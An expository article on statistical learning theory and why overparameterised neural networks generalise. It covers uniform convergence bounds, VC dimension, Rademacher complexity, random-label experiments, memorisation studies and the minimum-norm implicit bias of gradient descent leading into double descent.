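# Statistical learning theory and the implicit bias of overparameterised neural networks

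## What classical learning theory guarantees and what it assumes

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule learned from a limited set of examples will also work on new ones. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid its foundations around 1970. Under the classical guarantees, success on the examples carries over to new cases if there are enough examples relative to the richness of the set of rules the learner could have chosen from.

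Neural networks often fail to meet that condition. Many are overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit their training examples exactly. For such networks the classical guarantees are usually uninformative (for example, "the error is at most 1"), yet the networks often predict well. The usual explanation is that a network's design and training method favour some rules over others, so the set of rules it is likely to learn is much smaller than the set it could represent. Researchers call this preference implicit bias when it comes from the training procedure rather than from a penalty added to the objective. Whether this explanation repairs the classical theory or replaces it depends on exactly what the theory guarantees and assumes.

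### Learning from examples

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) begins with a newcomer to an island who wants to predict which papayas taste good. The newcomer records the colour and softness of some papayas, tastes them, and looks for a rule to apply to the papayas at tomorrow's market. This is supervised learning. Each example pairs an input (colour and softness) with a label (tasty or not), and a learning algorithm turns a list of m such pairs into a function from inputs to labels.

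The function's training error is the fraction of those m examples that it gets wrong. Its test error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. The learner can compute the training error but can only estimate the test error. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error, and most of the classical theorems give upper limits on it.

Empirical risk minimisation is the strategy of choosing the function with the lowest training error. If any function is allowed, it can overfit, choosing a function that fits the training data but does no better than chance on new data. Suppose half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike. A rule that repeats the recorded verdict for every papaya already tasted and answers "not tasty" for every other papaya has a training error of zero and a test error of one half.

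The classical remedy for overfitting is to choose a hypothesis class, the set of all functions the method could output, before looking at the data. For papayas, the class might be the rectangles in the colour-softness plane, with every papaya inside the rectangle predicted to be tasty. A small class protects against overfitting, but if no rectangle predicts taste well, tasting more papayas will not produce a good predictor.

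Restricting the class is one form of inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one function over another that fits the data equally well. Animals have inductive biases too. Rats learn to avoid a food that made them ill, but in experiments by Garcia and Koelling that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe, they failed to learn to avoid food that was followed by an electric shock. A learner can also prefer some functions within its class to others, and the debate over neural networks is mostly about these preferences.

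A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights are the adjustable parameters, and the wiring and the nonlinear function make up the architecture. The hypothesis class of a network is the set of all functions that its architecture can compute with some choice of weights. This class can be very large. A network with 2ⁿ + 1 units in a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can compute any yes-or-no function of n yes-or-no inputs, including any memorising rule like the newcomer's.

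Training usually means gradient descent. The weights start at small random values. The algorithm calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, a smooth stand-in for training error, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent calculates each step from one example or a small batch. Classical theory doesn't guarantee that either method will find the best weights. Exact empirical risk minimisation is NP-hard, which in practice means intractable in the worst case, even for threshold networks with one hidden layer of four units. In 2014 Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David presented gradient descent for networks as a heuristic that one could hope would work.

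### From one function to a whole class

Take a single function, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Its training error is an average of m independent outcomes, each 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and the expected value of that average is the test error. The situation is the same as in an opinion poll. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray:

P(|training error − test error| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

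If δ is the acceptable probability of failure, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/2m). With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε is about 0.006, so the training error is within about 0.6 percentage points of the test error. The same calculation justifies checking a finished model on held-out examples.

A function's training error is not a reliable guide to its error on new data if the learner chose the function because of its training error. If a thousand people each flip a fair coin ten times, more likely than not, at least one will get ten heads. It would be a mistake to conclude from that person's flips that the coin is biased. A learner that searches a large class of functions for the best fit can similarly choose one that fits the training data well only by chance.

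The classical way around this is to ask for more: that training error be close to test error for every function in the class at once. This property is uniform convergence. If it holds, it doesn't matter how the learner made its choice, because the guarantee already covers whatever it chose. To get it for a finite class H with |H| functions, apply the union bound, the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities:

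P(some function in H is off by more than ε) ≤ |H| · 2·exp(−2mε²).

Setting this equal to δ gives

ε = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

It follows that empirical risk minimisation chooses a function whose test error is within 2ε of the lowest in the class. The chosen function's test error is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than that of the function with the lowest test error, because the learner minimises training error. That function's training error is, in turn, at most its own test error plus ε.

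The derivation divides the total allowance for failure, δ, equally among the functions, so each receives δ/|H|. In a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions at 95% confidence, each share is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³, and ε must be large enough to make each function's chance of misleading the learner that small. The union bound also allows unequal shares, which lead to different guarantees, provided that they are fixed in advance and add up to no more than δ. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe equal weighting as the choice that expresses no prior preference. It makes the capacity term the same for every function, whether a plain rectangle or a list of memorised papayas, and the bound then depends on the class only through the number of functions it contains.

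The numbers for 50,000 examples at 95% confidence show what the choice costs:

| Hypothesis class | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|
| One function, fixed in advance | 0.006 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions | 0.08 |
| All networks with 4,500 weights of 32 bits | 1.0 |
| All networks with one million weights of 32 bits | 15 |

For a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, ln|H| is 693 and ln(2/δ) is 3.7. Dividing their sum by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of 0.08. The bound is this small, even though the class has more members than there are atoms in the observable universe, because it depends on the logarithm of the class's size. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million and the same calculation gives 15. Since no error rate can exceed 1, this bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules out no error rate.

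Many weight settings compute the same function, for instance when two hidden units trade places, so counting each function only once would tighten the bound. But with a thousand interchangeable hidden units, accounting for these swaps removes only about 8,500 of the 32 million bits. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would require either a class of roughly 1,440 bits with the same data, or about 1.1 billion examples for the million-weight network.

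### VC dimension

Measuring a class's capacity by counting its functions fails when the class is infinite, as with all rectangles with real-valued corners, and it treats almost identical functions as separate. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's measure avoids both problems by counting the labellings that a class can produce on a finite set of inputs.

A class of functions shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some function in the class produces exactly that labelling. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For example, each interval on a line defines a function that outputs 1 inside the interval and 0 outside. An interval can contain both of two points, only the first, only the second, or neither, which covers all four labellings, so the class shatters the pair. With three points, no interval contains the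 outer two and leaves out the middle one. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2, although the class contains infinitely many functions. For axis-aligned rectangles in the plane, it is 4.

In both examples the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, which is common but not always true. The class of sine-wave classifiers with one adjustable frequency has infinite VC dimension, because a high enough frequency can produce any labelling of suitably placed points. The class of thresholds on the numbers 1 to k has k members but VC dimension 1, however large k is.

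The VC dimension is useful because of a lemma that Sauer, Shelah and Perles proved independently. If the VC dimension is d, then on m inputs (with m larger than d + 1) the class can produce at most (em/d)ᵈ different labellings. For intervals and 50,000 points, this is under five billion, out of 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. To prove uniform convergence, one then replaces the test error with the error on a hypothetical second sample of m examples. Only the labellings of 2m points now matter, so an infinite class behaves like a finite one. The union bound applies again, with an equal share of the failure probability for each labelling instead of each function.

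This refinement helps little for large networks. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that with threshold units and W weights, the VC dimension is at most of the order of W log W. With smooth sigmoid units it can reach the order of W², though rounding the weights to a fixed number of bits lowers the limit to the order of W. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training examples, all these limits are still too large to give a useful guarantee.

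### Rademacher complexity

VC dimension depends on the hardest set of inputs that anyone could devise. It takes no account of where the data come from, as *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (2019) points out. Rademacher complexity, which Koltchinskii and Panchenko and then Bartlett and Mendelson brought into machine learning around 2000, measures a class on the inputs actually at hand. Attach to each training input xᵢ a sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, by flipping a fair coin. Find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with those signs. Then average over all the coin flips:

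R = (1/m) · E[ max over f in the class of Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

For an infinite class, a least upper bound replaces the maximum. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this quantity as the ability of a class to interpolate, or fit exactly, a random sign pattern. If the functions output +1 or −1, a class with a single member scores 0 and a class that can match every pattern scores 1. One can estimate the quantity by training repeatedly on randomly flipped labels, although *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) warns that this takes a lot of computation.

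The corresponding guarantee for two-label classification is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + R + 4·√(2·ln(4/δ)/m).

At 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.05, so the bound depends almost entirely on R. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that if a class cannot fit random noise well, training performance reliably predicts true performance. If the class can fit noise perfectly, R is 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. This is why experiments that train networks on random labels matter to the theory.

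R depends on the inputs but not on the labels. Multiplying a coin-flip sign by a fixed label gives another coin-flip sign, so a class has the same R whether the training labels are meaningful or nonsense. Even if a network learns well from real labels and badly from random ones, R is the same in both cases.

Rademacher complexity improves on parameter counting because it can take into account the size of the weights rather than their number. For linear functions whose weight vector has length at most B, on inputs of length at most r, the complexity is at most Br/√m, however many weights there are. A class with infinitely many parameters can therefore have low capacity if its weights are kept small. Much of the hope for implicit bias rests on finding that gradient descent imposes a similar limit without an explicit constraint.

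### Learning from any distribution

Uniform convergence is sufficient for learning. For classification with two labels it is also necessary, once "learning" has a strict enough definition. A class is learnable in the distribution-free sense if some algorithm and some sample size, depending only on ε and δ, bring the test error within ε of the best in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution produces the examples. The technical name is agnostic PAC learnability, for "probably approximately correct", a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning states that, for two-label classification, these three conditions are equivalent:

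- The class has finite VC dimension.
- The class has the uniform convergence property.
- The class is learnable in the distribution-free sense.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit the link between VC dimension and uniform convergence to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), and the link to PAC learning to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1989). For VC dimension d, a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples suffice for learning, and every algorithm needs at least a smaller constant times the same expression.

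To prove this lower bound, suppose the class shatters some set of 2m inputs. Let the distribution be uniform over those inputs, and label them by coin flips. A learner with m examples sees at most half of the inputs, and their labels carry no information about the others, so on average it is wrong on half of the unseen inputs. Its expected error, averaged over the labellings, is therefore at least 1/4, so at least one labelling gives this particular learner an expected error of at least 1/4. The class contains a function that gets this labelling entirely right, because it shatters the set. It follows that on this task the learner has test error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

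No algorithm, including gradient descent, can guarantee successful learning on every distribution when the VC dimension of the class far exceeds the number of examples. But the distribution on which a learner fails has patternless labels and is chosen to make that particular learner fail. The theorem is not evidence that photographs or sentences are like that. Its scope is also limited. Similar results hold for some regression problems, but in other learning problems a learner can succeed even though uniform convergence fails.

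### What the guarantees assume

The mathematics itself is not in doubt. Bagnall and Stewart proved the finite-class bound in the proof assistant Rocq in 2019 and used it to certify small neural networks, and *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) supplies a computer-checked proof of the Rademacher bound. If the results say little about large networks, the place to look is the assumptions:

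- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the new cases come from that same distribution. Papayas from another island fall outside the guarantee.
- The guarantee must hold for every distribution, including those in which the labels are pure noise. Rademacher complexity relaxes this for the inputs and, as above, not for the labels.
- The algorithm enters only through its hypothesis class, and the class must be settled before the data arrive. Two algorithms that search the same class get the same bound, however differently they search it.

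The results do not require the class to contain a perfect function, so two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different. They also do not require the learner to minimise the training error, because uniform convergence limits the gap for every function in the class. The limit therefore holds even though it is computationally hard to find the network with the lowest training error.

Under the third assumption, the guarantee has to hold whichever function the learner picks, and the only probability in the derivation is over the draw of the examples. It is therefore a misreading to say that classical theory assumes a random pick among the functions that fit, and that neural networks refute it by picking well. For example, suppose a learner ignores its data and always outputs the same million weights. The one-function calculation puts its gap at 0.006 or less with 95% confidence,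 but if its official class is all million-weight networks, the bound is 15. The bound is this large because it must also cover a learner that studies the training set and picks the function with the widest gap in the whole class. A learner that drew weights at random until they fitted the data would be another specific algorithm, and its behaviour would need its own analysis.

A network that generalises well contradicts no theorem, because its generalisation gap is below the upper bound. But a bound of 15 would also have held if the network had generalised poorly, so it cannot explain why the network generalised well.

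### A narrow and a broad sense of the theory

In the narrow sense, "classical learning theory" means uniform convergence over a fixed class of functions, those the architecture can compute. This includes the finite-class bound and bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. In the broad sense, it means any theorem that bounds test error given a random sample, which adds PAC-Bayes and stability bounds. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how much weight a prior chosen before training gives the learned function, and stability bounds depend on how much the output changes when one training example does. Zhao (2026) uses the broad sense in practice in *From Approximation to Emergence*, covering VC dimension and PAC-Bayes in one chapter and stability in the next. Zhao credits PAC-Bayes and stability with connecting algorithms to generalisation, and writes that a uniform convergence bound may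 be "valid but numerically loose in interpolating models".

Under the narrow reading, no discovery about gradient descent can improve the guarantee for a given architecture, because the formula does not include gradient descent. If implicit bias is why networks generalise, then the theory under this reading cannot explain why they do. One can try to account for implicit bias by restricting the class to the functions that training reaches, but this requires identifying that smaller class and showing that uniform convergence over it gives a useful bound.

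Under the broad reading, a theorem can legitimately take a learner's bias as an input, and the remaining task is to measure that bias. It has to be strong enough, and well enough understood, to bring the bound on test error below the error from guessing. It also has to favour functions that suit the task, since a strong preference for the wrong functions would leave the network with a small gap between training and test error but a high error on both.

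## Networks that can fit random labels

Counting weight settings gives a vacuous bound for a network with a million weights, but the count may overstate how much of the hypothesis class training can reach. If gradient descent reached only a small part of the class, the classical theory could apply to that part and might explain why networks generalise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea by training ordinary image classifiers on random labels, so that a photograph of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane". These labels had no connection with the images, so a network could fit them only by memorising them. The networks fitted them almost perfectly, although training should have failed if it could reach only well-behaved functions.

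### The randomisation test

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of Inception and Alexnet, which are convolutional networks (they apply the same small filters at every position in an image). They also trained two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. All four networks had at least 24 parameters per training image. The data came in six versions:

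- the true labels
- partly corrupted labels, where each image had a fixed probability of receiving a random class
- random labels for every image
- shuffled pixels, with one rearrangement for all images
- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for each image
- pure noise with the same mean and variance as the real images

The networks could fit the training data in every version, with the same training settings as for the true labels. These are the accuracies, in per cent, without any explicit regularisation (additions to training that discourage overfitting):

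| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Alexnet (small) | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| MLP, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. When some of the labels were corrupted, the training error was always zero, but the test error rose steadily as more labels were corrupted, towards the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. The networks were therefore learning from the remaining true labels while memorising the false ones. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2%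 training accuracy on random labels, although nobody had tuned its settings for the task.

Zhang and colleagues write that without regularisation all the models "still generalize very well". This overstates the performance of the MLPs, which score far above chance but have a generalisation gap of nearly 50 percentage points. The larger MLP has more parameters than Inception and fits the true labels equally well, so neither size nor training error explains why it generalises worse, and the likely explanation is architecture.

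### Training without explicit regularisation

Networks trained without regularisation still classify test images far better than chance, which weakens the classical defence that regularisation explains generalisation in practice. Three common regularisers are weight decay, which penalises large weights, dropout, which switches off random units during training, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, such as random crops. Removing weight decay and random cropping lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.05% to 85.75%, and Alexnet's from 81.22% to 76.07%. On ImageNet, removing all three regularisers lowered accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. Restoring data augmentation alone raised it to 72.95%, but augmentation does more than limit capacity, because it adds information about which changes to an image leave its class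 the same.

Regularisation also failed to prevent memorisation. With both dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. On CIFAR-10, however, Alexnet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation can improve generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### Why 2n + d weights are enough

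The same paper contains a short proof that even a simple network can fit any labelling. For any n distinct inputs with d coordinates each, a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any n outputs. It uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

c(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(⟨a, z⟩ − bⱼ, 0), with j running from 1 to n.

Here a is a direction with d entries, shared by all the hidden units. Each unit has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ. The proof chooses them in turn:

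1. Pick a direction a along which the n inputs land on n different numbers, and sort these so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Almost any direction works.
2. Place the thresholds between them, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. Unit j then outputs zero on every input before xⱼ and a positive number from xⱼ onwards.
3. Solve for the output weights in order. Only unit 1 is active on x₁, so w₁ sets the output there. Unit 2 joins in at x₂, and w₂ corrects the output there without disturbing x₁. Each later weight does the same for its own input.

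Suppose three inputs land on 1, 2 and 3, with target outputs 0, 1 and 0, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The output weights are then 0, 2 and −6. The equations for the weights form a triangular system with no zeros on its diagonal, so they always have a solution.

For the cropped CIFAR-10 images used in the experiments (d = 2,352), the construction needs 102,352 weights, about a twelfth as many as the smallest network in the table has. But it also needs 50,000 hidden units, and that network has 512, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Zhang and colleagues show that a deeper network can do the same with narrower layers.

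Later constructions use far fewer weights. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that about √n parameters suffice, up to logarithmic factors, if no two inputs are too close together. Known limits on VC dimension rule out a much smaller number of parameters. Their network encodes many labels in the digits of each weight, so each weight needs about √n bits and the total number of bits still grows roughly in proportion to n. All these proofs show that suitable weights exist, but the evidence that gradient descent finds weights that fit comes from the experiments.

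### What the result rules out

The construction proves that wide two-layer networks have a Rademacher complexity of 1 and a VC dimension of at least n, so both bounds are vacuous for these networks. The experiments make it very plausible that the same is true for the networks in the table.

The argument extends beyond these two measures. A bound that holds for every distribution must cover random labels, where the gap was about 0.90. If the bound doesn't depend on the labels, it must be at least 0.90 for the true labels too, although Inception's actual gap there was 0.14. Guessing also gives an error of 0.90, so the bound is vacuous. Stability bounds that take the worst case over all datasets fail in the same way, because that worst case doesn't depend on the labels either.

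Restricting the class to functions that gradient descent can reach on some dataset, including one with random labels, doesn't make it simple, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. If the smaller class were simple, training error would be close to test error for every function in it. Random labels force the test error up, so the training error would also have been high, but it was close to zero. This argument leaves open a narrower restriction to the functions that training reaches on real photographs with their real labels.

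None of this refutes a theorem. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a learner can succeed on a particular distribution without a guarantee that covers every distribution. The argument also doesn't apply to bounds that depend on the labels, such as those that use the margins of the trained network or the prior weight of the function it learned. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, has replied on such grounds that no rethinking is needed.

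With the same architecture, images and training algorithm, the generalisation gap was 0.14 for the real labels and 0.90 for random ones, so neither the function class nor the algorithm can explain the gap on its own. An explanation must also include how well the functions that training tends to find match the real labels.

### Wider networks and lower test error

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) had earlier reported signs that network size was the wrong measure of capacity. The paper describes networks with one hidden layer of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. The test error kept falling as more units were added, even once the weights outnumbered the examples, though it should have risen if size determined capacity.

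The 32-unit network had 3,520 weights, because the images had been shrunk to 100 pixels. At 32 bits per weight, it had far fewer possible settings than there are ways to assign ten digits to 50,000 images, so it could not have fitted most random labellings. It did fit the real labels, which shows how regular real labels can be.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether the wider networks had lower test error only because they could better represent the right answer. They trained a tiny network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced every label with that network's output. Any larger network could then represent the labels perfectly, yet test error still fell as width increased. It also fell when they randomised 5% of the labels. Results were almost identical with an optimiser that used the whole training set at each step, which counts against explanations that rely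 on the randomness of stochastic gradient descent.

They suggested that training favours weights with a small overall norm. They also asserted, without experimental evidence, that most weight settings that fit the data exactly would overfit badly. Much of the case for crediting the optimiser with good generalisation depends on that assertion.

### How training differs on real and random labels

A network that can memorise random labels might still learn differently when the labels are real. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) tested this by training an MLP 100 times from different starting weights, for one pass through the data each time, and recording how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If the network stored examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard to learn. On real data, the network classified some examples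 correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. On noise images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce. They varied more than chance on real images with random labels, so the network seems to have used some shared features of the images even then.

When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as it fitted the noise. Over the same period, the network's decision boundaries became more complicated, and imperceptible changes could alter its predictions for more of the images. Larger training sets also took longer to fit perfectly, and the increase was much greater for noise than for real data.

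Dropout made the networks fit random labels less well but barely reduced their accuracy on real ones. This qualifies the earlier finding about regularisation, because a regulariser that fails to prevent memorisation may still slow it down selectively. Arpit and colleagues concluded that a measure of capacity that leaves out the dataset is unlikely to explain generalisation. Their experiments show that these small networks learn patterns before they memorise, but do not explain why.

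### Kernel machines behave the same way

A kernel machine predicts using a learned weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and each training input. It is equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer is fixed. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, fitted such machines exactly to six real and two synthetic datasets, and test performance was at or near its best in every case. They computed some of the solutions directly from a formula, without gradient descent. Good generalisation after a perfect fit therefore requires neither depth nor iterative training, although the formula has its own bias because it selects the function with the smallest norm among those that fit the data.

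Kernel machines that fitted noisy labels exactly still generalised well in one synthetic task. The two classes overlapped so much that the best possible classifier would be wrong 15.9% of the time, yet the kernel machines' test error was within about 5 percentage points of that. Noise also makes this harder for theory to explain. A learner with zero training error must have a gap between training and test error at least as large as the noise level. A useful bound on that gap would therefore have to fall between the noise level and the error from guessing, which is a narrow range when noise is heavy.

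Bounds based on the norm of the function also perform poorly. Belkin and colleagues proved that, for noisy labels and smooth kernels, the norm of a classifier that fits n examples in d dimensions with a fixed margin grows at least as fast as A·exp(B·n^(1/d)), for constants A and B. Most norm-based bounds then grow without limit as n increases. The theorem is weak in high dimensions, since with d = 50 the term n^(1/d) rises only from 1.15 to 1.32 between a thousand and a million examples. Their measurements are stronger evidence. On an easy synthetic task, randomising 1% of the labels raised the norm more than tenfold, while the test error stayed at about 1%, the lowest possible.

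They also counted how many passes through the data kernel machines needed to fit MNIST. A Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak, needed 4 passes for true labels and 7 for random ones. The smoother Gaussian kernel needed 20 and 873. Yet the two kernels had very similar test accuracy, so how easily a method fits noise is a poor guide to how well it generalises.

### Tests on newer models

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues republished their paper as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, adding a survey of later work. They review tighter bounds, implicit bias and double descent (test error that falls, rises and falls again as models grow), and write that a full mathematical account "remains challenging". In the new conclusion, they compare the situation to the 1960s, when researchers proved guarantees for the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, that do not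 explain why nonlinear networks succeed.

Researchers have since applied versions of the test to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random sequences and found that they could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Counting 3.6 bits per weight instead of 32 would lower the classical bound for a million weights and 50,000 examples from 15 to 5, which is still vacuous.

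The random-label argument doesn't carry over to large language models that have far more training data than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens (words or parts of words). At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes out of about 7 terabytes of text, so it cannot interpolate its training data. If tokens were independent draws, which they are not, the finite-class formula with 16-bit weights would limit the gap in next-token error to about 0.05.

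Other experiments have found capacities lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels, with capacity again roughly proportional to size. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per parameter, possibly an underestimate, for a small set of trainable weights added to a pretrained language model.

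Starting weights also affect how easily a network fits random labels. In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026), networks that started from language-model weights reached 93.9% training accuracy on random CIFAR-10 labels, compared with 34.2% for networks trained from scratch. Wholly random labels contain no pattern, so the simpler reading is that pretraining made memorisation easier, although the paper presents the result as evidence that pretraining helps to extract meaningful patterns. The low figure from scratch also shows that not every architecture and training schedule fits random labels as readily as the networks of 2016 did.

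Memorisation also accompanies ordinary training. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet's true labels and attached an extra layer that tried to predict a random label for each image from the network's internal features. The extra layer did not influence the rest of the network, yet it reached about 70% accuracy. It failed when attached to an untrained network, so training on true labels had made individual images identifiable, though the classifier did not necessarily rely on this information. Penalising the network for carrying this information raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet but lowered it for a different network on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset with 100 classes. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorising helps when a dataset has too few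 examples of some kinds of image for the network to learn a shared pattern.

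## Linear regression: gradient descent picks the solution of smallest norm

When many weight settings fit the training data exactly, test error depends on which one training finds. Nobody has fully described which one that is for deep networks. For linear regression with more weights than examples, a short proof shows that gradient descent starting from zero finds the exact fit whose weights have the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). This is the simplest case of implicit bias, and one can calculate when it helps and when it harms.

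### The proof

A linear model multiplies each coordinate of an input x by a weight and adds up the results, written w·x. Suppose there are n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with numerical labels y₁, …, yₙ, and p weights, with p larger than n. Suppose also that no training input is a combination of the others. Infinitely many weight settings then fit the data exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error, ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², selects one of them:

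1. The gradient is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ, the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's current error on it. Every step therefore adds a combination of training inputs to the weights.
2. If the weights start at zero, they are a combination of training inputs at every step. With a small enough step size they converge to an exact fit, ŵ, which is also such a combination.
3. Any other exact fit equals ŵ + v for some v. Both settings give the same predictions on the training inputs, so v·xᵢ = 0 for every i. Hence v is perpendicular to all the inputs, and so to ŵ.
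4. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared norm of ŵ + v is the squared norm of ŵ plus that of v, so ŵ has the smallest norm.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar proof. The argument also applies to stochastic gradient descent when it converges to an exact fit, because each step adds multiples of one or a few inputs to the weights.

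The weights a and b fit a single example with input (2, 1) and label 5 if 2a + b = 5. From (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), then (1.75, 0.875), halving the remaining distance to (2, 1) each time. The norm of (2, 1) is about 2.24, compared with 2.5 for (2.5, 0) and 5 for (0, 5), which also fit the example exactly.

### Starting point and parameterisation

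If training starts at (0, 5), the error is already zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay there. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, derive the general rule that the limit is ŵ plus the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all the training inputs, which training never changes. For example, (1, −2) is perpendicular to (2, 1), so training that starts there ends at (3, −1). Gradient descent thus finds the exact fit closest to its starting point, which is the smallest-norm fit only if the perpendicular part of the starting weights is zero.

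The bias also depends on how the weights map to functions. Suppose someone records the first coordinate in smaller units, so that the input (2, 1) becomes (20, 1). The class of functions is the same, but gradient descent from zero now finds a ≈ 2.49 and b ≈ 0.01 in the old units, and the prediction for a new input of (0, 1) drops from 1 to about 0.01. Changing the optimiser also changes the solution. In the original units, a method that uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient moves a and b by equal amounts and, with small steps, ends near (5/3, 5/3).

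Some neural networks behave almost like linear regression. Very wide networks can fit their data while their weights barely move from their random starting values. In this regime, known as lazy training, the output is almost a linear function of the change in the weights, and gradient descent finds an exact fit that requires nearly the smallest change. Hastie and colleagues caution that networks ordinarily learn their features during training, whereas linear regression takes its features as given. With the losses common in classification, gradient descent favours large margins instead.

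### Double descent

The smallest-norm rule helps explain double descent, a pattern that classical theory did not predict. As a model gains weights, its test error often falls, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, but the peak was not new. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) cites related work going back to 1989.

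The peak comes from noise in the labels. Suppose the true rule is to add the two coordinates of the input, and the training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The correct labels are 2 and 2.1, and the only weights that fit them exactly are the true ones, (1, 1). If noise raises the second label by 0.1, the only exact fit becomes (0, 2). An error of 0.1 in one label moves the weights by a distance of 1.41 because the two inputs are so similar that only large weights can separate their labels.

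Now suppose the inputs have a third coordinate on which they differ, making them (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1.1, −1). The smallest-norm fit to a sum of two sets of labels is the sum of the two separate fits, so the noise changes the weights by the smallest-norm fit to labels of 0 and 0.1, which has a norm of only 0.06. Extra weights give the model more ways to fit the same noise, so smaller changes are enough.

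Hastie and colleagues calculated the whole curve for inputs whose p coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Let r² be the squared norm of the true weights, σ² the variance of the label noise and γ = p/n. As n and p grow together, the expected squared error on new inputs, leaving out the noise in the new labels themselves, approaches

- σ² · γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1,
- r² · (1 − 1/γ) + σ² · 1/(γ − 1) if γ > 1.

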